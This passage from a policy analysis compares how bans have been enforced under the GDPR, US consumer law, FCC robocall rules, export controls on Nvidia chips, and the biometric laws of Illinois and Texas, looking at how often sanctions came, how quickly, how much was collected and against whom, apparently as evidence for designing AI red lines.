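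Counting the fines under each ban would be fairly easy. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) searched 4,206 enforcement decisions from the law's first five years and found 205 that cited Article 17, which gives people a right to have their data erased. The same method would work for Articles 9, 22 and 44. However, it would not show how many breaches occurred, and many decisions cite both a ban and a standard.

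The evidence so far suggests that the three bans have been enforced very differently. Fines for misusing sensitive data are fairly common, and the EDPB says that authorities typically fine when health data is involved. Fines for unlawful transfers are rarer but very large. The three on Meta, TikTok and Uber total €2.02 billion, a third of the value of all fines in the CMS database.

Complaints about transfers have still moved slowly. noyb filed 101 of them over websites that used tools from Google or Meta. By August 2023, noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) listed 73 as pending. noyb had won nine, partly won three and lost one. Authorities had therefore decided few of the complaints, though they nearly always agreed with noyb when they did. In another ten cases the authority stopped investigating, mostly because the website had dropped the tool, as noyb wanted. A count of sanctions would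 treat those ten cases as failures.

The ban on automated decisions has the weakest record. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls the earlier ban in the EU's 1995 data protection directive a "dead letter" and predicts that the new version will see little use as well. One reason is that the ban covers only decisions made solely by a computer, so a company can avoid it by having an employee take part. Another is presumably that rejected applicants can't tell whether a person looked at their file.

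The ban still has some effect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be a prohibited decision if companies give it decisive weight. In August 2024 noyb complained about the credit agency KSV1870 on behalf of a man whom an Austrian energy supplier had automatically turned down because of such a score. The Austrian authority found a breach of Article 22 and ordered the agency to stop running automated credit checks on him without his consent. noyb mentions no fine. The order covers only the complainant, so everyone else the agency scores would have to rely on it to apply the decision to them too.

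In these histories, whether regulators enforce a rule seems to depend more on how easily someone can discover a breach than on whether the rule is worded as a ban. Outsiders can often see that a website sends data to an American company by inspecting its traffic, but an automated refusal looks much like any other refusal.

### Bans in consumer law

There is less enforcement data for consumer bans than for data protection, and it counts cases from a later stage. A European privacy authority counts every complaint as a case, whereas the FTC usually announces a case only when it sues or settles. Nearly all the FTC's announced cases therefore end in some kind of order, so a sanction rate calculated from them would be close to 100% and would be a poor measure of how often complaints lead to sanctions.

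The US children's privacy rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) has the longest enforcement record. It prohibits websites and apps aimed at children under 13 from collecting personal information from those children without a parent's verifiable consent. The rule took effect in April 2000. A year later the FTC obtained its first civil penalties under the rule, a total of $100,000 from the operators of three websites. It has brought only a few dozen cases since, while children's apps and websites multiplied, but the targets became much larger. Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million in 2019, and Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022, the largest penalty under the rule at the time.

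COPPA's rule is also less clear-cut than it looks. A general-audience service breaks it only if it actually knows that it is collecting data from a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages.

The FTC's ban on fake reviews is much newer, having taken effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews generated by AI. Fake reviews were already illegal under the general standard against deception. In 2019, for example, the FTC obtained a $12.8 million judgment against a seller of diet pills that had paid for Amazon reviews, then suspended most of it once the seller paid $50,000. The new rule lets the agency seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. In December 2025, 14 months after the ban took effect, the FTC sent ten companies warning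 letters, which are not sanctions.

Enforcement of bans on hazardous products is harder to measure. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban a dangerous product, and federal law also forbids shops to sell recalled products. The commission's penalties mostly punish companies for reporting defects late, so their total is a poor measure of how often it enforces the bans. It does sometimes enforce them against large firms. In 2022 the retailer TJX agreed to pay $13 million for selling recalled products.

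A 2005 EU directive includes a blacklist of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Its original 31 entries included pyramid schemes and false claims that an offer is about to end. National laws had to apply it from December 2007. The blacklist is probably the closest consumer-law equivalent to a list of AI red lines, but it has the poorest statistics. National authorities and courts enforce it separately, often alongside the directive's general standard of fairness. There appears to be no EU-wide count of penalties, so the time to first sanction and the largest fine are unknown.

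| Measure | GDPR | Consumer bans |
|---|---|---|
| How often | A fine in 1.3% of cases, 2018–2023 | A few dozen COPPA cases since 2000; no EU-wide count for the blacklist |
| How quickly | First fines within about seven months; nearly six years for some noyb complaints | One year to the first COPPA penalties; warning letters on fake reviews after 14 months |
| Against whom | Many small targets, but large technology firms account for most of the money; largest fine €1.2 billion | Under COPPA, small websites first and large firms later; $275 million from Epic Games in 2022 |

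## Official counts: telecommunications and export control

Published totals for GDPR fines don't show how much companies paid, but payment records exist for American robocall fines. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained them in 2019 through a freedom of information request, and Fox News republished part of its article. Since 2015 the FCC had ordered robocallers and other illegal telemarketers to pay $208.4 million, and the government had collected $6,790, or about 0.003%.

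### How the FCC fines a robocaller

The FCC starts with a "notice of apparent liability", which proposes a fine and sets out the laws and facts behind it. The recipient can object in writing. If the objections fail, the FCC issues the fine, formally called a forfeiture order. If the recipient doesn't pay, the FCC can only refer the case to the Justice Department, and any trial starts from scratch. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the FCC's findings carry no weight with the jury.

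Until the end of 2019, the FCC had to warn a robocaller before it could propose a fine. Congress then removed that step and gave the agency four years instead of one to act on intentional violations, according to the FCC.

The case of Steve Kramer, who arranged the calls imitating President Biden, reached the Justice Department less than 11 months after the calls. Other cases have taken much longer. The FCC fined the marketer Kenneth Moser in 2020 but didn't refer his case to the department until March 2023. By then, more than two of the department's five years to sue had passed.

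The Justice Department often doesn't sue. It actively pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the others, it often couldn't find the violators or had more urgent work.

### What the fines brought in

A single $120 million fine made up more than half of the $208.4 million. The FCC imposed it in 2018 on a robocalling business and its owner for more than 96 million calls with falsified caller IDs. Excluding that fine raises the collection rate only to 0.008%.

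The FTC did better. Since 2004 it had won or requested about $1.5 billion in robocall and Do Not Call cases and collected $121 million, or about 8%. This total includes refunds for fraud victims as well as penalties. The FTC also got its money mostly through court judgments, which defendants have to obey, whereas an FCC order is only a step toward a lawsuit.

Some trade reports have mixed up the two agencies' figures. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, attributes the $1.5 billion to FCC orders and compares it with the FTC's $121 million. This makes the FCC's collection rate look about 2,500 times higher than it was.

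All of these figures are more than seven years old. More recently, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the FTC had collected nearly $400 million from violators since the Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003. If the FTC counted the money the same way both times, it collected more than twice as much in the six or seven years after the *Journal*'s article as in the fifteen years before it. That could reflect better collection or larger cases. Telling which would require an equally recent total for the sums that courts awarded.

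The FCC shows less sign of improvement. It reports that the government collected nothing in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service writes that the Justice Department "recovered" $9.9 million that year from an Idaho man who had made thousands of robocalls with falsified caller IDs. Both statements could be true if the department won a judgment but the man had not yet paid. In another case that year, a company accused of facilitating billions of illegal robocalls accepted a $10 million penalty, but the order suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

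### Is the FCC unwilling or unable?

Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center told the *Journal* that public enforcement against robocalls was "a joke". The law firm Kelley Drye disagreed. Its *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues* blames the FCC's weak powers and the kind of people it fined, rather than a lack of will.

Companies that need an FCC licence usually settle early to stay on good terms with their regulator, so their cases rarely reach a forfeiture order. The orders go disproportionately to individuals and small firms with little money, some of them abroad. Suppose the FCC brings 20 cases for $1 million each. Fifteen licensed companies settle and pay in full, while five insolvent robocallers receive forfeiture orders and pay nothing. The collection rate on forfeiture orders is 0%, but the FCC has collected 75% of the money it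 sought.

For example, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for his calls, which he did not pay. It also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

Kelley Drye convincingly explains why the fines go unpaid, but the explanation doesn't entirely excuse the government. The firm itself thinks the FCC imposed fines it very likely knew it could never collect, perhaps to send a message or put the offenders out of business. A $120 million fine on someone who can pay only $100,000 deters him no more than a $100,000 fine would. The Justice Department also often chooses to give other cases priority.

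### Fines without a jury

Robocallers ignored their fines, but the large mobile carriers argued in court that the FCC couldn't impose fines through its own proceedings. In 2024 the Supreme Court had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from imposing fines for securities fraud this way, because the defendants were entitled to a jury. AT&T made the same argument against its $57 million fine over location data.

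The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2025 and cancelled the fine. It reasoned that the FCC had already "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" by the time a jury could hear the case. Two other appeals courts upheld similar fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in June 2026 by eight votes to one.

The FCC won because its orders are weak. The SEC could take its fines out of people's wages or tax refunds, but the FCC can't even hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings, although it can consider the facts behind the fine. Justice Thomas, who dissented, would have returned the carriers' money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

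The ruling may make the FCC's fines harder to collect from large companies too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that more of them may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, although the cost of a trial and damage to their reputations will discourage some. At least eleven other federal laws have similar procedures. If Congress wanted an agency to fine AI developers, it might have to choose between this model and letting the agency bring its own cases before a jury.

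### Cutting companies off

The FCC can also remove a phone company from its Robocall Mitigation Database, a sanction that doesn't depend on payment. Phone companies must register in the database and describe how they prevent illegal calls. If one is removed, every other American phone company has to refuse its calls.

In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had turned up in efforts to trace illegal calls to their source, and more than 1,200 others later that month. It cut off another 14 in September 2026 and gave the rest of the industry two days to begin blocking them.

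The FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies in one month, whereas it had referred only ten unpaid robocall and caller-ID fines to the Justice Department in the seven years to the end of 2024. Counting only fines would miss most of its enforcement. But removals are not directly comparable to fines. The FCC can remove a company for inadequate paperwork, without proof that it carried illegal calls, and the owners may be able to start again under another name. A removal also punishes the company that carried the calls, while the person who made them can look for another carrier. Even so, theory predicts that a ban is easier to enforce against a few identifiable companies than against many anonymous ones, and the FCC seems to have reached the same conclusion.

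### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Governments can cut off a company quickly, but removing its equipment from a working network is slow and expensive. In November 2019 the FCC prohibited carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a national security threat. It formally designated the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as such threats in June 2020. A law passed in March 2020 also required subsidised carriers to remove their equipment from existing networks. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale in the United States.

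Many of the affected carriers were small rural companies that had bought the equipment legally. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 to reimburse them, but the FCC approved about $5 billion in costs. The agency could therefore cover only 39.5% of each carrier's claim, and carriers had to find the rest or wait. Congress did not make another $3.08 billion available until December 2024, four and a half years after the FCC had designated the two manufacturers.

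Carriers were supposed to finish removing the equipment within a year of their first reimbursement payment, but the FCC granted many extensions, so some networks still contained it years after the ban. The share removed nationally is hard to establish, partly because the reimbursement programme covers only carriers with up to ten million customers. The FCC knew which carriers had the equipment, and most of them were willing to remove it if somebody paid, so the delay had little to do with detection or fines.

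### Export penalties

Export-control penalties are much larger than robocall fines, and they fall on companies that can pay them. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 over semiconductor technology that had reached China illegally. That figure covers only one technology and one destination, so it understates the bureau's total penalties.

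Two companies accounted for at least four-fifths of the money. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, received a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay the bureau $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had passed technology to a Chinese university that the US government links to simulations of nuclear explosions.

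Apart from its settlements with ZTE, the bureau's largest penalty appears to be the $300 million that the hard-drive manufacturer Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. Seagate had sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without a licence. Although its penalty was larger than that of Applied Materials, it was a much weaker deterrent relative to the sales:

| Company | Unlawful sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Break-even chance of a penalty at a 25% profit margin |
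|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126m | $252m | 200% | 12.5% |
| Seagate | $1,100m | $300m | 27% | 92% |

The 25% margin is an assumption. The last column follows Becker in comparing the gain with the expected penalty. At that margin, Seagate would have earned $275 million from the sales. A $300 million penalty would make such sales not worthwhile only if the company was almost certain to receive it.

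The law limits the civil penalty on a large deal to twice its value, which is what Applied Materials paid. Even the maximum penalty therefore deters a company only if the chance of receiving it is greater than half the company's profit margin. For a smuggler who doubles his money, half the sale price is profit, so that chance would have to exceed 25%. Wilful violations can also carry up to 20 years in prison, which adds some deterrence.

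The bureau's resources are growing. Congress recently approved an extra $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, and the bureau plans to place officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut reports would double the export-control workforce. This implies a current workforce of a little over 500. The requested budget is still less than a fifth of the value of the servers in one alleged smuggling scheme. Because most investigations take years, the new staff may not produce many penalties before the end of the decade, and those penalties will be weak evidence of whether smuggling has increased.

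### The Nvidia cases

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from Nvidia. Prosecutors have brought at least five cases over efforts to smuggle them, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants. The table gives the date of the first public charges or guilty plea in each case.

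| Case | Date | Defendants | Alleged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | October 2025 | 3 people and 1 company | At least $160m of chips exported or nearly exported |
| Tampa | November 2025 | 4 people | $3.9m in payments from China |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | 3 people | $2.5bn of servers bought, at least $510m of them sent to China |
| Georgia | March 2026 | 3 people | A $170m order that was never completed |
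| Los Angeles | October 2026 | 1 person | More than $300m of servers |

The total depends on what counts as smuggled. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of $974 million, which leaves out the Georgia case and, of the Super Micro servers, includes only the $510 million worth that prosecutors have specifically traced to China. Including everything the intermediary in the Super Micro case bought would bring the total to nearly $3 billion. Neither total is an estimate of all smuggling, which would include shipments that nobody caught.

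The Houston case produced guilty pleas first. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Wire China reports that another company wired Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo that sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 Nvidia chips. Some of the chips were H200s, which Nvidia itself was preparing to make for Chinese customers by March 2026. Prosecutors allege that another defendant's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

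In the Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged four people living in the United States, one of them on a student visa. Prosecutors say the group used a fake property company to send 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and pretended that it would use them itself, while a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the equipment and counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China.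 Before a visit from government inspectors, two brokers allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas.

One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, remains at large. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people in a separate case over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

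Prosecutors have been fairly quick compared with data protection authorities. Hsu pleaded guilty about 12 months after the first exports. Charges in Tampa came about 13 months after the first shipments that prosecutors described in detail, although CyberScoop reports that the group began in 2023. Charges in the Super Micro case came about 29 months after the alleged scheme began in October 2023, and those in the Georgia case about 34 months after the defendants allegedly began conspiring in May 2023.

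These intervals probably make enforcement look faster than it is, because they leave out smugglers from 2023 and 2024 whom investigators haven't caught yet. A charge also comes before any sanction, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, nearly four years after the scheme began. Contested cases can also fail, and in one of the five a judge has excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes.

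### Who is charged and who sells the chips

Most of the defendants are brokers, owners of little-known companies or people who allegedly helped them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced in October the indictment of Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles. Liaw, who sat on Supermicro's board, is a prominent exception. But Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and neither is Nvidia.

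This makes legal sense because a criminal conviction generally requires proof that the defendant knew the export was illegal, and the brokers left plenty of evidence. In the Georgia case, one defendant allegedly replied to a draft advertisement with "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". By contrast, prosecutors portray Super Micro's compliance department as a victim of the deception.

But a manufacturer earns the same revenue whether its servers stay in Malaysia or continue to China. If it risks prosecution only when it knows where they are going, it has a financial reason not to investigate too closely. Super Micro does face some pressure, since the SEC has subpoenaed it twice. Nvidia says that its checks have led to prosecutions and that it provides no support for smuggled systems.

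The Georgia case suggests that sellers can stop smuggling when they do look closely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the defendants ordered 750 servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand, and paid more than $20 million toward them. The seller noticed that an email included someone from a firm in China but nobody from the Thai company. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai customer and failed. The sale fell through, as did a second one in 2024, about two years before anyone was charged. A count of sanctions would not have included either of these stopped sales.

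The government penalises large companies when their own staff or subsidiaries make illegal exports, as it did with Applied Materials and Cadence. It has been less willing to hold manufacturers responsible for what customers later do with their products. Ukrainian citizens are trying to establish that responsibility in Texas, where they are suing Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics over chips found in Russian missiles and drones. The companies have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales.

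## How long bans took to reach large firms and firms abroad

Official counts show how often authorities impose fines, but not why one case takes nine months and another ten years. Individual cases can show where the time went and why a company did or didn't pay. But they are a poor guide to how often authorities enforce a ban, because the famous cases are those with the largest sums or the best-known defendants. The cases below include the largest GDPR fine to date.

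### Facebook's transfers to the United States

The GDPR bans sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the 1995 directive it replaced had a similar ban. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded the privacy group noyb, complained in June 2013 that Facebook was breaking the directive's ban. His complaint followed Edward Snowden's revelations about how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023, 118 months after the complaint.

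| Period | Months | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 – October 2015 | 27 | The Irish regulator refuses to investigate; the EU's Court of Justice strikes down the first EU–US transfer agreement |
| October 2015 – July 2020 | 57 | Litigation over Facebook's other legal grounds; the court strikes down the second agreement |
| July 2020 – May 2021 | 10 | The DPC opens an inquiry, which the Irish High Court pauses |
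| May 2021 – July 2022 | 14 | The DPC investigates and drafts a decision |
| July 2022 – May 2023 | 10 | Other national authorities object, and the EDPB settles the dispute |

The DPC needed about 14 of the 118 months to investigate and write its draft. The first 84 months went mostly to litigation over what the law required. Both EU–US agreements failed because American surveillance practices did not meet European standards (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). According to Fortune (2023), the 2020 ruling also undermined the standard contract terms that were Facebook's fallback, because a contract between companies could not protect the data from American surveillance either. Facebook continued the transfers.

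Schrems told Fortune that Meta had "knowingly broken the law to make a profit for 10 years". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, responded that the DPC had initially accepted that the company acted in good faith, DIGIT reports. Ten years overstates how long any breach was deliberate, since the law was unsettled for most of that time. The fine covers only transfers since 16 July 2020, the date of the second ruling, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). The sanction came 34 months after that ruling. But a complainant has to wait for the litigation too, and the three sets of court proceedings in this case cost more than €10 million.

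Meta also came close to avoiding the fine. The Data Protection Commission (2023) proposed only to suspend the transfers and argued that anything more would be disproportionate. Four of the 47 authorities it consulted wanted a fine as well, and the EDPB agreed with them.

The suspension never took effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes that Meta had until 12 October 2023 to comply. On 10 July the European Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. A Meta spokesperson announced in an update to Clegg and Newstead's company blog post, *Our Response to the Decision on Facebook’s EU-US Data Transfers* (2023), that the company would rely on the framework from 7 September. This gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers five weeks before it would have had to suspend them. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician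 Philippe Latombe has appealed.

The ban had some effect, mainly by putting pressure on the American government. To make the third agreement possible, President Biden signed an order in October 2022 that limited surveillance and let Europeans take complaints to a new review court. If these safeguards are adequate, which critics doubt, Europeans' data became safer even though Meta never stopped sending it to America.

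### €4 billion in fines, €20 million paid

Meta had still not paid the €1.2 billion in April 2026, nearly three years after the decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public register, lists the fine as "Pending Appeal". The register also makes it possible to calculate a collection rate for Ireland. The DPC had collected about €20 million of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%. But the rate depends heavily on the size of the fine:

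| Size of fine | Number imposed | Number collected |
|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 23 | 20 |
| Over €1 million | 12 | 1 |

The DPC had collected only one large fine, €17 million from Meta. Companies had appealed against the other eleven. After the DPC fined Google in September 2026, its fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

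An earlier article, The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), makes small offenders look less likely to pay than they are. It reports that less than 10% of the 2020 fines have been paid, but the register lists all six as collected. The newspaper seems to have compared the fines imposed each year with the money received that year.

The large fines are unpaid because Irish law does not make a fine payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal postpones that. A county council fined €50,000 has little reason to appeal. Meta, however, gains about €109 million by postponing a €1.2 billion fine for a year, at the 10% discount rate used earlier and if no interest accrues, so appealing can be worthwhile even if it expects to lose. Meta has the money to pay, unlike the robocallers who ignored the FCC, so Ireland may eventually collect most of these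 fines unless courts annul them, as Luxembourg's courts did with Amazon's fine.

### TikTok and Uber

An appeal can suspend an order to stop as well as a fine. In September 2021 the DPC opened an inquiry into TikTok, whose employees in China could view European users' data remotely. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025, 43 months later, and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers. In November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the order until it could decide TikTok's appeal. Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* reports that the judge found "the evidence of loss is robust", whereas harm to users' rights was uncertain. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place in April 2026.

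That reasoning favours companies whose business depends on the banned practice. They can document what they would lose by stopping, but users usually can't prove that a foreign government has read their data. Theory predicts that firms will resist longest over practices central to their business, and here that dependence also helped TikTok obtain a delay.

In June 2026 the High Court agreed that TikTok had broken the law but set aside the order to stop sending data to China. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains that the DPC had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why the company's privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. The DPC's chair said that any new sanction would mean restarting the process, with a fresh right of appeal (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). Meanwhile TikTok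 could keep sending the data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). Stanciuc also reports that the court upheld the fine, but Newman (2026) reports that the appeal against it was still undecided in mid-July (*TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*).

The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in August 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without a valid legal basis for more than two years. Uber said it would appeal. It had already ended the breach in late 2023 by joining the Data Privacy Framework. A political agreement ended the breach for both Meta and Uber. TikTok has no such option, because the EU has no equivalent agreement with China.

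Enforcement can also be slow against domestic companies. Sweden's authority took more than four years to fine Spotify, a Swedish company, about €5 million over a 2019 complaint, and noyb had to go to court over the authority's inaction.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. *The New York Times* brought it to wide attention in January 2020. In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and other groups complained to the authorities in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom.

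| Date | Authority | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Italy | €20 million |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7.5 million |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million |

Italy acted against Clearview within nine months of the complaints and France within 17, far faster than Ireland acted against Meta. Clearview had no European headquarters, so the GDPR's system of lead authorities did not apply, and each country could act without waiting for Ireland or negotiating a joint decision. Clearview also did little to defend itself in most of these cases.

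The fines come to about €105 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. If a company doesn't pay an Italian fine, Italy can seize its Italian bank accounts or property, but Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU. To collect from Clearview in the US, Italy would need help from an American court, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Most US states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but these typically exclude fines and penalties. Clearview also had no European licence to lose. In Becker's terms, the chance of a sanction was high, but the sanction cost the company almost nothing.

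Clearview did contest the British fine, and a tribunal cancelled it in October 2023, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The tribunal accepted that British data protection law could reach an American company, but thought the law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), without deciding whether the £7.5 million fine should stand. Clearview then got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. That appeal was still pending in March 2026, nearly four years after the fine.

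Even after a final British victory, collecting the money would still be a problem. The ruling on jurisdiction could matter more for foreign companies that do have British assets, because it confirms that collecting and sorting people's images can count as monitoring them even if no human looks at the results.

The fines did not stop the scraping either. In 2022 the British regulator said Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, puts it at more than 60 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the images show Europeans, but Clearview has not indicated that it excludes them.

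European authorities had more success against Clearview's customers than against the company. Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in February 2021 for using the tool, a year before any authority fined Clearview. The Dutch authority warned in 2024 that Dutch organisations using Clearview could also expect large fines. The GDPR therefore seems to have closed the European market to Clearview without removing Europeans from its database.

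The remaining option was to pursue the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection offences can carry a prison sentence. A conviction could make it risky for executives to travel to Europe, even if the company never opened an office there. However, prosecutors may decline to bring a case.

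Clearview responded much more to lawsuits at home. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in May 2020 under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and two years later the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses throughout the United States. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment to settle a separate group of lawsuits, so it gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, which the parties valued at about $52 million.

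### Texas and Illinois

Since October 2008, Illinois law has required companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, and has let people sue over violations. Texas adopted a similar ban in 2001 and revised it in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

In December 2010, Facebook announced a feature that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested whom to tag, which was a new situation for both laws. The two cases are useful to compare because the company and the feature were the same in both states.

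| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Ban first in force | October 2008 | September 2001 |
| Who can sue | The person affected | The attorney general |
| Maximum award or penalty | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Lawsuit against Facebook | April 2015 | February 2022 |
| Months from feature to lawsuit | 52 | 134 |
| Settlement | $650 million, approved February 2021 | $1.4 billion, July 2024 |
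| Months from lawsuit to settlement | 71 | 29 |

The Texas lawsuit was the first under the state's ban and came more than 20 years after the ban first took effect. The first settlement came after nearly 23 years. The Illinois and Texas settlements were similar in size relative to population, at about $51 and $47 per resident.

Facebook, now Meta, paid its Illinois settlement only after objectors had lost an appeal, and about 1.6 million people claimed a share. Meta also agreed to pay Texas over five years, starting with $500 million. The company has billions of dollars and a large business in the United States. Clearview's fines in Europe were much smaller, but nobody there could make it pay.

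Facebook had announced in November 2021 that it would close the feature and delete more than a billion face templates. The announcement came after the Illinois settlement but before Texas sued, so the Texas suit can't have ended the practice, although the threat of one may have contributed. When Meta began testing facial recognition again in October 2024, this time to detect scams that used celebrities' faces, it initially left out Illinois and Texas, apparently because of their bans.

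Texas sued Google over biometric data in October 2022 and settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. The settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of the money was for the biometric claims. Google had agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million in Illinois over face grouping in Google Photos. Google said the Texas settlement concerned policies it had changed long before and required no new changes to its products.

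### Does the right to sue explain the difference?

Who can sue explains the number of cases well. Lawyers have filed well over a thousand lawsuits under the Illinois law, whereas Texas brought two in 2022 after bringing none for two decades. Washington state passed a biometric law in 2017 that only its attorney general can enforce, and there appears to have been no public case under it. Three states are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if attorneys general have many other priorities and plaintiffs' lawyers earn their living from such suits.

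The right to sue explains the speed of enforcement less well. People in Illinois could sue from 2008, but nobody did until 2015, six and a half years later. Lawsuits became common only around 2017 and increased sharply after January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the breach of the law itself. Employers had also started using fingerprint scanners to record working hours, which gave many more people a claim. The right to sue was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the increase.

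The size of the awards probably matters too. If a company scans 10,000 employees' fingerprints without consent and each can claim $1,000, the case is worth up to $10 million. Without fixed damages, each employee would have to prove a loss, and most would have none. The GDPR also lets people sue for compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must show actual damage. So most Europeans whose faces are in Clearview's database would get little by suing, and they would still have to collect it from an American company.

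Private lawsuits may also have helped Texas. By the time it sued Facebook, the Illinois plaintiffs had spent years establishing how the feature worked, and Facebook had shown that it would pay a large sum to end such a case. Texas finished in 29 months, less than half the time the Illinois case took. It also relied partly on hired private law firms, with the same kind of lawyers who bring cases in Illinois. If private suits made the Texas case easier, comparing the two states understates what the right to sue achieved.

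Most private lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy law concerned employees' fingerprints rather than technology companies' products, and defendants ranged from the railway company BNSF to small local employers. Plaintiffs' lawyers sued large companies, as theory predicts, but they also sued many firms that an attorney general would probably have left alone.

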